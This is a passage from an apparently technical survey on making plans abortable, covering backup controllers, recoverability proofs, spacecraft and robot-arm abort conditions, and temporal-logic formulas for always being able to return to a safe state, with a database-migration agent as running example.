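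However, a single fixed rule may fail to return the system to safety from a state where another rule would succeed. According to *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), the size of the recoverable set depends on the choice of backup policy. In the database, a routine that always undoes the move covers A, B and C up to minute 3, and needs 12 minutes. A routine that undoes the move in B and finishes it in C covers every step of the agent's plan, and needs 5 minutes. Engineers can also enlarge the target set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes part of a backward reachable set, proves that this part is control-invariant and uses it as a larger backup set.

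A backup set may not be a safe set in the sense that an abort needs. For example, an aeroplane's circles over a safe area form a backup set, but an abort routine that flies them can never end.

Van Wijk and colleagues build a filter that uses availability to enforce recurrence. It keeps the system in states from which the backup controller can return it to the target set in a time T_b, shorter than T. A clock measures how long the system has been away from the set. The ordinary controller, corrected where necessary, may continue until the clock reaches T − T_b. The backup controller then takes over and returns the system to the set by the time the clock reaches T.

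The filter was tested on a simulated racing drone that must track its position by viewing beacons with its camera. The drone may not go longer than 6 seconds without a beacon in view, and the return takes 2.2 seconds, so it can keep racing for 3.8 seconds after it loses sight of the beacons. The backup controller took over twice, once to make the drone climb and steady itself and once to make it descend. The drone still passed both gates.

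An owner could call off the race at any moment by using the same 2.2-second return, so the part of the filter that keeps the return available is also an abort guarantee. The guarantee covers only where the backup flight ends, so any obstacle along the way would need a separate check.

### Recovery in a bounded number of samples

A real monitor samples the system only at intervals. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, account for this in their version of the condition. They divide a vehicle's states into four levels of risk: *safer*, *safe*, *unsafe* and *bad*. Despite its name, *safe* is the alarm level. When the monitor detects that the vehicle is at this level, it switches control from the ordinary, unverified controller to a simpler, trusted one. The system is recoverable within t samples if it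 is always back at *safer* t samples after an alarm and never enters *bad*, though it may pass through *unsafe* in the meantime.

The monitor must sample often enough not to miss anything important, which Nigam and Talcott define in three ways. Under the strictest definition, the risk level changes at most once between two samples. A looser one allows the vehicle to enter a neighbouring level and leave it again unseen. The loosest rules out only an unseen visit to *bad* between two samples that are both at least two levels above it. The vehicle must also not jump past the alarm level from one sample to the next. Nigam and Talcott prove that if the interval between samples meets these requirements, checking a single recovery of t samples from the alarm level is enough for the guarantee to hold for runs of any length.

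One test case is a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The level depends on the distance that would remain to the crossing if the car braked fully to a stop, divided by its current speed: at least 3 seconds is *safer*, 2 to 3 is *safe*, 1 to 2 is *unsafe*, and less than 1 is *bad*. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it is *safer* at 36.25 metres or more from the crossing and *bad* at less than 16.25 metres.

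With a sample every 0.1 seconds, their program searched for counterexamples over all the permitted speeds and positions at once. It found that these levels don't work, because a car moving very slowly half a metre from the crossing could not get back to *safer*. Nigam and Talcott then counted very slow and very distant cars as *safer* too. With that change, the trusted controller always recovers within five samples, but not always within four.

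The fastest case shows why the bound is five samples. At the lower edge of the alarm level, a car at 10 m/s has 20 metres to spare. Full braking lowers the speed but leaves the 20 metres unchanged. The car is back at *safer* once it slows to 6.67 m/s, the speed at which it would take three seconds to travel 20 metres. Braking to that speed takes 0.42 seconds. If *safer* required 5 seconds to spare, the car would have to slow to 4 m/s, which takes 0.75 seconds. This agrees with the program's result that five samples were no longer enough.

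Recovery within the deadline was still certain when the sensor that locates the pedestrian had errors of 10% or 12.5% of the distance, but not when the errors were 33% or 50%. In a second scenario, where one car follows another, a cautious controller was enough for recovery as long as the car in front braked normally. If the car in front could brake hard, recovery required a controller that always made an emergency stop.

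These proofs cover every case in the stated range, which simulation cannot do. But the destination is weaker than a safe set. A car 40 metres from the crossing at 10 m/s is at *safer*, yet without intervention it would reach the crossing in four seconds and drive over it.

### Recovering and then staying recovered

A system that reaches an acceptable state on time may leave it again at once. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore use two time limits. They write their condition in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measured quantities with time bounds attached:

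¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

Here φ is the desired property, for instance "orders are flowing", and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. U means "until" and G means "always". The formula means that φ may be false until some moment no later than α and must then stay true for a period β. Chen and colleagues call these two parts *recoverability* and *durability*.

They explain why simpler formulas fall short. "Always φ" forbids even a brief lapse. "φ within α" and "whenever φ fails, it holds again within α" can both be true even if each recovery lasts only an instant. They also reject "within α, φ begins to hold for β", because a system could recover briefly, lapse, and still satisfy the formula with a later, longer recovery. Their own formula evaluates the first recovery instead.

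They report two numbers instead of a yes or no: how long before α the system recovered, and how much longer than β the recovery lasted. A negative number means the system missed that limit. With α = 10 minutes and β = 60 minutes, the agent that keeps freezing orders for ten minutes and releasing them for one scores 0 for recoverability and −59 for durability.

In one case study, a simulated delivery drone should stay at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building. If it gets closer, it should move back out within 4 seconds and then keep its distance for at least 4 seconds. The drone came too close several times as it spiralled upwards with its load. The worst lapse took 4.25 seconds to correct, which exceeded the limit, and the drone then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds.

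A faster return to the safe set can reduce durability, which is how long the system then stays there. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has drifted out of its lane. If it steers back sharply, it returns sooner but may overshoot and leave the lane again, while gentler steering takes longer but keeps it in the lane. The paper's controller computes all the combinations of return time and durability in which neither can improve without the other getting worse, and a separate rule chooses among them.

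If an abort ends in a safe set and the agent halts on arrival, durability follows automatically. It has to be shown separately when the agent stays switched on and may resume the plan, or when the system needs active control to stay where it is.

### Setting the deadline

The return time in the table is counted from the start of the abort routine. Before that, somebody has to notice a problem and pass on the order, and the plan keeps running in the meantime. If this takes a time δ, the system is safe after δ plus the return time from the state that the plan has reached by then. Suppose someone at the firm sees at minute 2 of C that the new database is faulty, and only A will do. An immediate undo would take 12 minutes. If the order takes two minutes to arrive, the agent will already be finishing, and the return will take 34 minutes. With a two-minute delay, the firm has to order the abort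 by minute 1 to get the short undo.

Nigam and Talcott allow for some delay by spacing the risk levels for a following car so that, before it breaks the distance rule, it can misjudge its distance for two samples at *safer*, one at *safe* and none at *unsafe*. The surroundings also change during the return, so, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* points out, a filter has to compare each point of the simulated return with where the obstacles will be at that moment. Likewise, a twelve-minute undo that is possible at noon may be impossible just before a nightly job locks the old database.

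The deadline also determines which kind of abort is possible. If the firm accepts A, D and E and insists on 5 minutes, then in C only finishing the move is fast enough. The short deadline, though it looks cautious, forces the agent to complete a plan that its owner has called off. With 12 minutes, an undo is possible up to minute 3. But a long deadline allows more harm during the return, when the condition forbids only failure states. A 35-minute abort that kept orders frozen for half an hour would pass unless the firm also limited how long the freeze could last.

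For physical systems there is also a bound on how far things can go wrong between visits. Siegelmann and colleagues show that a system under a fixed rule that returns to a set within τ never strays further from it than

F · (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L

where F is the system's greatest speed inside the set and L measures how quickly neighbouring runs drift apart. If L is positive, doubling the time allowed more than doubles the possible distance.

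Nigam and Talcott describe the choice of deadline as a compromise. If it is too short, no controller can meet it with the car's brakes, and if it is too long, the car spends more time at a raised risk. A program can compute the shortest deadline a given plan can meet. The tolerable delay depends on the harm done in the meantime, and only the people who would bear that harm, or someone answerable to them, can decide it. If the tolerable delay is shorter than the shortest deadline the plan can meet, the plan has to change.

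A single deadline for the whole plan may be too crude. Taking half an hour to return from D does the firm little harm, because customers can order as usual while the agent works, but the same delay in B, where orders are frozen, would be a serious loss. The firm can set a separate deadline for each state without changing the backward computation, which already produces the shortest return time from every state.

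## Abort conditions computed for spacecraft, cars and robots

Engineers have computed abort conditions for several machines whose motion they can predict well. The cases differ mainly in where the abort ends and how long the guarantee lasts.

### Passive and active safety in spacecraft rendezvous

A spacecraft approaching another to dock (the *chaser*) is heading for something it must not hit, and it keeps moving if its thrusters fail. *Abort-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptic Orbits* (Aguilar Marsillach, Di Cairano and Weiss, 2022) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. A state is *passively safe* if a halt is enough, meaning that the chaser, with all its thrusters off, will stay clear of an exclusion region around the target for a set time. It is *actively safe* if the chaser can still abort by steering clear of that region with the thrust it has left after a partial failure.

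Passive safety is stricter than active safety, because a chaser with working thrusters can always leave them off. Passive safety becomes impossible very close to the target, so missions relax the requirement in stages. Near the International Space Station, NASA's convention uses a large ellipsoid with a smaller keep-out sphere inside it. The chaser must first be passively safe with respect to the ellipsoid, then the sphere. Closer in, it must be actively safe with respect to a region that roughly follows the station's shape. For the final approach, the planner drops the abort constraints because the chaser has to touch the station.

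Aguilar Marsillach and colleagues find the dangerous states by working backwards from the exclusion region. For each number of steps j, they compute the states from which the chaser will be inside the region exactly j steps later, however it uses its remaining thrust. The union of these sets is the *abort-unsafe* region. Their chaser has eight thrusters, which can fail in 255 combinations, so the designers choose which failures to guard against and merge their unsafe regions. A failure that leaves less thrust has a larger unsafe region.

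This calculation is exact at the sampled moments when all thrusters are off, but it can miss a collision when some thrust is left. Suppose the chaser is heading straight for the region, and its last working thruster can only speed it up or slow it down. Speeding up puts it inside the region only at step 3, and slowing down puts it inside only at step 4. It enters the region either way, but it is not inside at the same step in both cases, so the union doesn't contain its state. The published proof does not account for this case. Such cases should be rare when the chaser takes many steps to cross the region. The deletion procedure for the viability kernel would not miss them.

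The chaser's controller repeatedly plans a path some steps ahead, avoiding the unsafe region, and carries out only the first step. The region consists of many overlapping pieces, and planning a path around all of them takes too long, so at each planned step the controller places a flat boundary between the chaser and the nearest pieces. The path has to stay on the chaser's side of the boundary. If the controller finds no acceptable path at some step, the chaser is still outside the unsafe region and can abort from where it is. In simulations that included an approach to the space station, the chaser could abort safely after several thrusters had failed, and it drifted clear after all of them had failed.

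### A six-hour guarantee near the Moon

In *Projection-Free Computation of Robust Controllable Sets with Constrained Zonotopes*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024) apply active safety to a simulated approach to the Lunar Gateway, a planned station in orbit around the Moon. The approaching spacecraft, or chaser, starts 3 kilometres away and has to reach a small target region 500 metres from the station. The failure states are those in which the chaser is inside a 200-metre-wide cube around the station.

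In each 20-minute time step, the chaser can change its velocity by up to a third of a metre per second along each axis. After a failure it can manage only a tenth of that, each burn may be off by up to a sixtieth of a metre per second, and its measurements of position and velocity also contain errors. The controller plans 2 hours ahead. From every state on the planned path, the chaser must be able to stay out of the cube for 6 hours after a failure, despite any errors within their limits.

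Vinod and colleagues compute the states that allow an abort, whereas the earlier study computed those that don't. For each face of the cube, they find the states from which the chaser can stay on the outer side of that face for all 18 steps. A planned state is acceptable if it passes this test for at least one face. Since one strategy must work for all 18 steps, a chaser that can change when it collides but can't avoid colliding fails the test. But the test also rejects states from which the chaser could escape only by passing around a corner of the cube, from one face to another.

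The state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and the usual exact calculations run into numerical problems in six dimensions. The *constrained zonotopes* of the title are shapes that a computer can store and combine efficiently. Each is a slice through a cube in a space of many dimensions, projected onto the six dimensions of the state. The program errs on the side of leaving out acceptable states. It computed the 385 sets needed for the approach in 7.5 seconds.

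The chaser reached its target region in 200 minutes, and its burns added up to 1.07 metres per second. Its path curved away from the cube throughout. It covered the distance at an average of about 0.2 metres per second. If gravity is ignored, cancelling that speed with a tenth of the normal thrust takes at least four burns, spread over an hour, so a chaser that aimed straight at the station could easily be unable to stop in time. Vinod and colleagues also simulated a failure at each of the ten steps, with errors chosen to push the chaser towards the cube, and it stayed outside every time. They did not run the same approach without the abort condition, so it is unknown how much extra fuel and time the condition requires.

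Near the target, the escape paths bunched up in front of the cube, which the study attributes to its cautious test. It adds that on a real mission the chaser would receive a go or no-go decision at about this point, like the final confirmation in the database example.

The guarantee also ends after six hours. At that moment the chaser only has to be outside the cube, and may be moving towards it. If nobody has repaired the thrusters or otherwise intervened by then, the chaser could still collide with the station.

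In *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016) avoid this by having the abort end in a circular orbit that never enters an ellipsoid around the target. Their planner builds a path from sample points, and it uses a point only if a single burn, made there or while coasting on from it, can put the chaser into such an orbit. The burn must still be possible after any of a given set of thruster failures. In the model, the chaser then stays clear forever without further thrust. The orbit is therefore a safe set as defined at the outset, unlike "outside the cube after six hours". They also object that passive safety over a limited period can ignore manoeuvres that would save the mission.

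### Overtaking cars and circling aircraft

For a car overtaking on a two-lane road, an abort ends in the car's own lane, and there are two ways to get there. Suppose a car at 25 m/s is passing a lorry at 20 m/s, and can pull in once it is 20 metres ahead of the lorry or 20 metres behind it. It can finish at its present speed or drop back by slowing to 15 m/s. Another car is coming the other way at 25 m/s. If changes of speed take no time, the car needs the following stretch of clear road in front of it:

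| Position of the overtaking car | To finish | To drop back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres behind the lorry | 300 m | 80 m |
| Level with the lorry | 200 m | 160 m |
| 10 metres ahead of the lorry | 100 m | 240 m |

If the oncoming car is 180 metres away, a driver level with the lorry has to drop back, and one 10 metres ahead of it has to finish overtaking. The worst position is about 2 metres ahead, where dropping back and finishing each need 178 metres. A planner that always keeps at least 178 metres of road clear can always get the car back into its lane. If the owner accepts only dropping back as an abort, the planner has to keep up to 320 metres clear and also make sure that no other car closes the gap behind the lorry.

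A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, but it can fly circles in a safe area, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest, which leads to a similar rule. The aircraft starts a new manoeuvre only after its planner has found an obstacle-free circle that it can enter at the end. If the next check fails or takes too long, the aircraft flies the circle it already has, and can plan again there for as long as its fuel lasts. The space this requires depends mainly on speed. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 71 metres, so each manoeuvre has to end beside a clear area more than 140 metres wide, with a further allowance for wind.

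### The safe task abortion procedure for robot arms

A robot arm that swings quickly towards the limit of a joint may be unable to brake in time, like the car approaching a wall. Engineers often steer such arms by *model predictive control*, which the spacecraft controllers above also use. The controller plans N steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. The arm may follow a good plan into a state from which the controller can find no further plan. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever it finds a plan at the first step, it also finds one at every later step.

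The standard way to guarantee this is to require that every plan end in a control-invariant set. For most robots, nobody can compute such a set exactly. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, train a neural network to estimate it. The network takes the joints' positions and direction of motion, and estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without exceeding a limit. The researchers then lower this speed by a safety margin, for instance 10%, and the states below the reduced speed form the learned set.

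Even if the arm can stop from every state in the learned set, the set need not be control-invariant. On the way to rest the arm may pass through states that the network has wrongly left out. The controller can then fail to find a plan although the arm is in no danger. For these cases Lunardi and colleagues add an abort routine, which uses two processors:

1. As long as all goes well, the first processor makes a new plan every 5 milliseconds. Each plan covers 35 steps and ends in the learned set.
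2. When it finds no plan, the arm keeps following the last valid one, which leads to a known state in the learned set.
3. Meanwhile, the second processor computes a movement that starts from that known state and brings the arm to rest.
4. If the first processor finds a new plan before the arm reaches that state, the task continues. Otherwise the arm carries out the movement to rest.

The routine works because the second processor can compute while the arm carries out the remaining steps of the old plan. The processor had about 170 milliseconds and never needed more than 130. The guarantee assumes that the arm moves exactly as the model predicts, that the second processor always finishes in time, and that the arm can stop from every state in the learned set. The learned set does not have to be control-invariant.

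Lunardi and colleagues also propose a more flexible controller. It requires a state in the plan, not necessarily the last, to lie in the learned set. Each step brings the arm one step closer to that state. Whenever a new plan also ends in the set, the requirement moves back towards the end of the plan. If the arm reaches the required state before this happens, the controller aborts.

They tested the controllers on a simulated arm with three joints. The arm had to reach a position very close to the limit of one joint, from 100 different starting positions. The table shows how many runs ended in each way.

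| Controller | Safety margin | Completed | Safely aborted | Exceeded a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition on where plans end | – | 69 | – | 31 |
| Plans end in the learned set, with abort | 2% | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| Plans end in the learned set, with abort | 10% | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Moving requirement, with abort | 2% | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| Moving requirement, with abort | 10% | 77 | 20 | 3 |

In these runs, making the plan abortable did not reduce the number of completed tasks. But the controller with the moving requirement, which gave the best result, has only one 5-millisecond step to compute the movement to rest once it decides to abort. The hardware could not yet meet this limit, since the calculation took up to 80 milliseconds. The simulation assumed that the result would be ready in time.

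### When the abort itself fails

In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) present a controller that solves up to 35 planning problems at once, each requiring the arm to be in the learned set at a different step. It then uses the plan that meets this requirement furthest in the future, and aborts only when it has run out of such plans. They ran 500 simulations for each controller, and again assumed that the movement to rest would be ready within one step.

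With a safety margin of 2%, the arm exceeded a limit in 13.4% of the runs. The new controller's aborts failed 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the older controller. Fontanari and colleagues examined the states in which the aborts began and found that the new controller triggered them when the joint was, on average, closer to its limit. It found more ways to continue, so it aborted later, when there was less room to stop.

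A margin of 15% brought the failures down to 1.8% of all runs, although 37% of the aborts still failed. The controller also completed more tasks with a larger margin, though the team had expected it to complete fewer. Each margin had its own set of starting positions, so the comparison isn't exact. The overall failure rate of 1.8% is a poor guide to what happens when the abort is needed. The abort routine guarantees safety only if the arm can stop from every state in the learned set, and in these runs it often couldn't.

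### A weaker condition than invariance

The 2023 study also claimed that its controller always finds a new plan even if the learned set is only recurrent, meaning that the arm can always return to it within N steps. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) corrects the proof, which assumed that the state in which the arm meets the requirement stays the same from one plan to the next. But the controller replans at every step and may replace that state with one that needs a different number of steps to return. The number of steps left in the plan may then never match the number the arm needs.

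The corrected condition asks for one number K, no greater than N, that works for the whole set S:

from every state in S, the arm can be back in S after exactly K steps

A looser condition is enough for the controller that solves many problems at once. There must be a number r < N such that whenever the arm can reach S in r steps, it can also reach S in more than r steps and at most N. The arm can then always postpone its return, and the controller always has a plan.

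Lunardi and colleagues tested 100,000 states near the boundary of each learned set to see how often these conditions failed. For an arm with four moving joints, ordinary control invariance failed in 0.91% of the states, the condition with a single K in 0.69%, and the loosest condition in 0.02%. This helps explain why the newer controllers do better in practice. But none of the conditions held everywhere, so none of the controllers is guaranteed to find a plan, and the arm still needs its abort routine.

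The 2026 study also sped up the computation of the abort. Lunardi and colleagues limited the movement to rest to 45 steps, and the program now computes it in a single round of improvement instead of repeating until the answer settles. In 423 measured aborts, the computation took 1.7 milliseconds on average and less than 5 milliseconds in all but 0.24% of cases. This is fast enough for one processor to handle both planning and stopping, switching from one to the other within one step. Once the arm is at rest, it can try the task again.

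In 400 simulated runs per controller, the four-jointed arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground without touching either. With plans of 45 steps and a margin above 30%, the controller with the moving requirement failed in less than 2% of the runs. Its movements were up to about 18% worse than the best possible ones, on a measure that combines distance from the target with effort. Smaller margins reduced this gap to about 15% but caused more failures. A simpler controller, which requires every plan to end with the arm at rest, never failed. Each of its plans already contains a complete abort, so it needs neither a learned set nor a separate routine. Its movements were more than 30% worse than the best possible, and the gap grew steeply when the plans were shorter. The learned set thus makes the arm faster but allows occasional failures.

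The proof of safety assumes that the plan meets the learned set's condition, but the program does not check this after each calculation. Lunardi and colleagues found that insisting on this check caused many unnecessary aborts.

The controller also ran on a real six-joint arm, which followed a handheld box as a person led it towards obstacles. The arm stayed within its limits and hit nothing. Because of friction in the joints, the controller used its own predictions of the arm's position instead of measurements, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would respond to an unexpected push.

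The studies count the arm as at rest if some action keeps it there, but an arm stretched out against gravity usually needs its motors to stay still. Lunardi and colleagues therefore hand over to a controller that holds it in place. The arm can be left alone only if it has brakes that lock when the power goes off. Without such brakes, the abort ends only in a backup set.

### Why these conditions could be computed

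All these calculations need a reliable model of how the machine moves. When Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and other physical properties of the simulated arm without updating the controller's model, failures became more frequent. They could reduce the failures by leaving a wider margin around the joint limits and obstacles, but had to set that margin by hand.

The machines' models also have few dimensions. The spacecraft has six, and the simulated arms have between six and ten. Generating the training data took about 10 hours for the arm with four moving joints and 72 hours for the arm with five, which used twice as many data points. For the real arm, the engineers reused the five-joint network and held the sixth joint still whenever they applied the safety condition. Simpler equations of motion allow more dimensions. Vinod and colleagues handled a chain of 50 masses joined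 by springs, which has 100 dimensions, in under 13 seconds because its equations are linear.

Finally, people agree on where the machine should end up. An arm at rest, a car in its own lane and a spacecraft in an orbit that misses the station are acceptable whatever the reason for the abort. The orders database is far simpler to compute, but its acceptable end state depends on why the plan was aborted.

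## Temporal logic: always eventually safe, and always able to become safe

Like most software, the orders database moves between distinct states rather than following equations of motion. Computer scientists check such systems with *temporal logics*, languages for statements about what happens over time. Two are widely used: *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, and *computation tree logic* (CTL), which Emerson and Clarke introduced in 1981 (Khalimov, *Reactive Synthesis*, 2018). An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if all its runs do. A CTL formula describes the tree of possible futures, which branches wherever more than one thing can happen next.

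### Four formulas

Both logics write G for "always" and F for "eventually", and both include the present moment. CTL puts A in front of these letters for "on every run from here", or E for "on some run from here". EF p is true in a state if p holds at some moment on at least one run from that state, and AF p is true if this happens on every run. AG p is true if p holds at every moment on every run. *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers* (Hossain and Laroussinie, 2020) gives the exact definitions.

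The letters A, E and F also label states of the orders database. Here, "state A" and "state E" mean those database states, and "the corrupt state" means the database's failure state.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| GF safe | At every moment of the run, the run is in the safe set then or later |
| AG EF safe | From every state the system can reach, some run leads to the safe set |
| AG AF safe | From every state the system can reach, every run leads to the safe set |
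| AG(abort order → AF safe) | Whenever an abort order comes, every run from there leads to the safe set |

The arrow means "implies". Adding a time limit to the last formula, as in signal temporal logic, gives AG(abort order → AF≤T safe), which requires the system to reach the safe set within T steps of the order.

Every run of a system satisfies GF safe if and only if the system satisfies AG AF safe, because a run from a reachable state is the remainder of a run from the start. GF safe is still useful separately because one can also check it on a single run, such as the one the plan's owner expects.

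AG EF safe is the availability condition without a deadline, and it is easy to misread. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) paraphrases a formula of this form as "At all paths p holds after some time", which describes AF p. AG EF p allows runs on which p never holds, as long as a state where p holds is reachable from every point of the run.

None of the four formulas rules out a failure on the way to the safe set. Replacing AF safe with A(allowed U safe) does, by requiring the system to stay in allowed states on every run until it reaches the safe set. The database doesn't need this change because it can't leave its corrupt state.

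### Halts and aborts must be in the model

Suppose the firm's plan is modelled exactly as written, with no halts or abort orders. The run passes through states A to D and then stays in state E, which is in the safe set, so it satisfies GF safe. Every state in this model has exactly one successor, so only one run starts from each state, and "some run from here" means the same as "every run from here". GF safe, AG EF safe and AG AF safe are therefore equivalent in this model, and all three hold. The fourth formula also holds, because no abort order ever comes.

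Yet if the agent halts at minute 5 of C, the records become corrupt ten minutes later. Checking a formula cannot reveal this if the model leaves out the halt. If the modeller adds a halt as a possible move at every step, the system can reach the corrupt state, and AG EF safe and AG AF safe both fail. They would fail even if the split orders did no damage, because an agent that halts in B never gets back to the safe set. The uninterrupted run still satisfies GF safe.

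Abort orders also need their own moves, and after an order only the abort routine should act. If the plan's remaining steps stay available, AG EF safe can hold merely because the agent could finish the plan its owner has called off. The fourth formula holds with a 5-minute deadline if the routine undoes in B and finishes in C, but it fails if the routine always undoes, because the order may come after minute 3 of C.

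If only the old database is acceptable, the formula to check is AG EF back, where "back" is true only in state A. It fails because the agent eventually deletes the old database, and no path leads from state E to state A. Because AG covers every state that the system can reach, the formula is false even at the start of the plan, when the agent could still easily turn back. AG EF back holds if the firm removes the deletion from the plan and the routine finishes the move first whenever an immediate undo would be too late. The return may then take 34 minutes, and the formula sets no limit on that time.

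### Why LTL cannot express "always possible"

For example, a system might have two states, p and q. In p it can stay where it is or move to q, and in q it stays forever. AG EF q holds because the system is always either in q or able to move there. Without the move from p to q, the only run starting in p stays in p forever, so AG EF q fails for a system that starts there.

No LTL formula means the same as AG EF q. Suppose some formula φ did. Then φ would be true of the first system, and therefore of all its runs, including the one that stays in p for ever. That is the only run of the second system, so φ would be true of the second system too. But AG EF q is false of the second system, which contradicts the assumption that the two formulas mean the same.

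The general reason is that deleting moves only removes runs. An LTL formula that was true of all the runs is still true of those that remain, whereas a statement about what is possible may depend on the deleted move. This can cause trouble when programmers turn a design into working software, which usually does only some of the things the design allowed. The software still satisfies every LTL property of the design, even if nobody implemented an undo that the design allowed. The formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne notes in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026) that this step, called refinement, doesn't preserve possibility properties. He also reports that the two specification tools he mainly uses, TLA+ and Alloy, have no built-in way to state them. His favourite example of such a property failing is a computer that its user can't shut down because the settings program keeps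 interrupting.

*Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) has an even simpler example of a formula whose meaning differs between the two kinds of logic. "The next action is *a* or something else" is always true as a statement about runs, because every run continues somehow, but as a statement about what a process can do, it is false when the process is stuck.

LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot, so *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* describes their expressive powers as incomparable. An example is FG safe, "eventually the run stays in the safe set for good". Suppose the agent can wait in state A indefinitely, but once it starts the move it carries on to D and stays there. Every run satisfies FG safe, because the agent either waits forever or ends in D. The closest CTL formula, AF AG safe, is false here because on the run where the agent waits forever, it could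 still start the move at any moment and leave the safe set. The logic CTL* contains both LTL and CTL.

### Proving that a return is always possible

Someone who works only with LTL can still prove that a return is always possible in a particular system. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) writes the system's rules into the statement to be proved: after every finite beginning of a run, the rules allow a continuation on which q comes true. He then looks for a stricter set of rules that permits only moves the system could already make, can take over after any beginning, and leads to q when followed.

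In his example, a system keeps two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1 in either direction. y may never become 17, but it always can, because the system can move x to 0 and then move y to 17. From x = 3 and y = 5, this takes 3 + 12 = 15 steps.

The stricter rules are in effect an abort routine, so an engineer who writes down such a routine and shows that it works from every reachable state has proved AG EF safe. Lamport also shows that such rules exist whenever q is always possible. The rule "make a move that shortens the shortest route to q" will do, although someone still has to prove the necessary facts about individual moves.

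### "Might" and "will"

Lamport doubts that such a property is worth wanting for its own sake. In his note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he argues that it isn't interesting to know that a system might produce the right answer. Users want to know that it will never produce a wrong one and that it will eventually produce an answer.

He is right about what happens after an abort order. The owner wants the plan to end, and AF safe requires this while EF safe doesn't. If an order can come at every step, the fourth formula already implies AG EF safe, because in one possible future the order comes and the abort routine reaches a safe state. AG EF safe is most useful before anyone has written the routine. Suppose the model contains every move that the agent or a routine could make. If EF safe is false at some step of the plan, no routine can reach a safe state from that step, so the plan has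 to change.

Valmari (2015), in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, gives a practical reason for accepting the weaker property, EF safe. Proving AF often requires a *fairness assumption*, for instance that a move which stays possible will eventually happen. If an abort routine keeps trying to reconnect to a database until it succeeds, AF safe is false because on one run every attempt fails. A fairness assumption excludes that run, but Valmari finds such assumptions hard to teach to software engineers and hard to combine with the methods that make checking fast. EF safe needs no such assumption. He concedes that it may be too weak for some purposes but considers it much better than nothing.

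The failed attempts matter for an abort. Excluding the run by assumption makes the formula true without making the connection more reliable. It is better to add a second route to safety that doesn't need the connection, such as a job on the database server.

### When no abort order ever comes

The fourth formula holds in any model without abort orders, however dangerous the plan is. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true. Wayne describes the same problem using a worker program that should eventually leave its "Retry" state. A checking tool confirms this property, but the result means nothing if the worker can never enter that state. To check that it can, he asks the tool to prove that the worker never retries and makes sure the proof fails.

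For an abortable plan, it isn't enough that an order can come at some point. A model in which the owner can call off the move only in state A would pass, and so would one in which the order can come only after the agent has finished. The additional condition is

AG(plan running → EX abort order)

where EX means "in some possible next state". Lamport recommends checks of this kind, because a model should allow every event that the system cannot prevent, such as a user pressing a key. An abort order is another such event. He also points out that the ability to do something at the very next step is an ordinary safety property. A tool can verify it by looking at each state separately.

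Leaving out a halt can hide errors in a less obvious way. Valmari demonstrates this with Peterson's algorithm, which makes several programs take turns at something that only one may do at a time. To get its turn, a program has to pass a series of gates. It may pass a gate when no other program is trying to pass the same gate or a later one, or when another program arrives behind it at the same gate. A numbering mistake in Valmari's first model made a program that wasn't trying to get a turn look as if it were standing at the first gate. He used his tool to check whether a given program could always get its turn eventually, a property of the form AG EF, and the tool found no error.

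The mistake did no harm because the programs in the model never stopped requesting turns, so another one always eventually reached the gate and let the waiting program through. Valmari then let each program stop for good instead of requesting another turn. With two programs, the tool immediately found a run in which one stopped and the other waited at the first gate forever. The orders database has the same weakness. While the orders are split, the website depends on the agent to continue, and a model in which the agent always continues cannot reveal that weakness.

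A model is *AG EF terminating* if, from every state it can reach, it can also reach a terminal state, one in which nothing more happens. More generally, Valmari recommends that modellers aim for this property and treat its absence as an error. In such a model, AG EF safe is true exactly when every terminal state is in the safe set, because the system cannot leave a terminal state outside the set, and if all of them are inside, it can always reach one. The modeller then only has to check the terminal states. If the agent in the database may halt at any step, these are states A, B, D and E, each with the agent halted, and the corrupt state. B and the corrupt state are outside the safe set, so AG EF safe is false.

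This also reduces the computation needed for the check. Tools for large systems try to explore only some of the possible orders of events. Valmari proves that, for AG EF terminating models, a simple version of this method keeps all the terminal states and misses no safety errors. The tool can also verify from the reduced model that the full model is AG EF terminating.

### What a monitor can refute

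A *monitor* is a program that observes a system while it runs. It observes only a finite part of one run, so it can refute a formula only if no continuation of that part could make the formula true. This matches Lamport's characterisation of a safety property as one that a run violates, if at all, at some definite moment.

The bounded form of the fourth formula meets this requirement. Suppose the deadline is 5 minutes and an abort order comes at minute 2 of C. If the orders are still split at minute 7, the system has violated the formula, and nothing that happens later can change that. But a monitor can never confirm the formula, because a later abort order might go unanswered.

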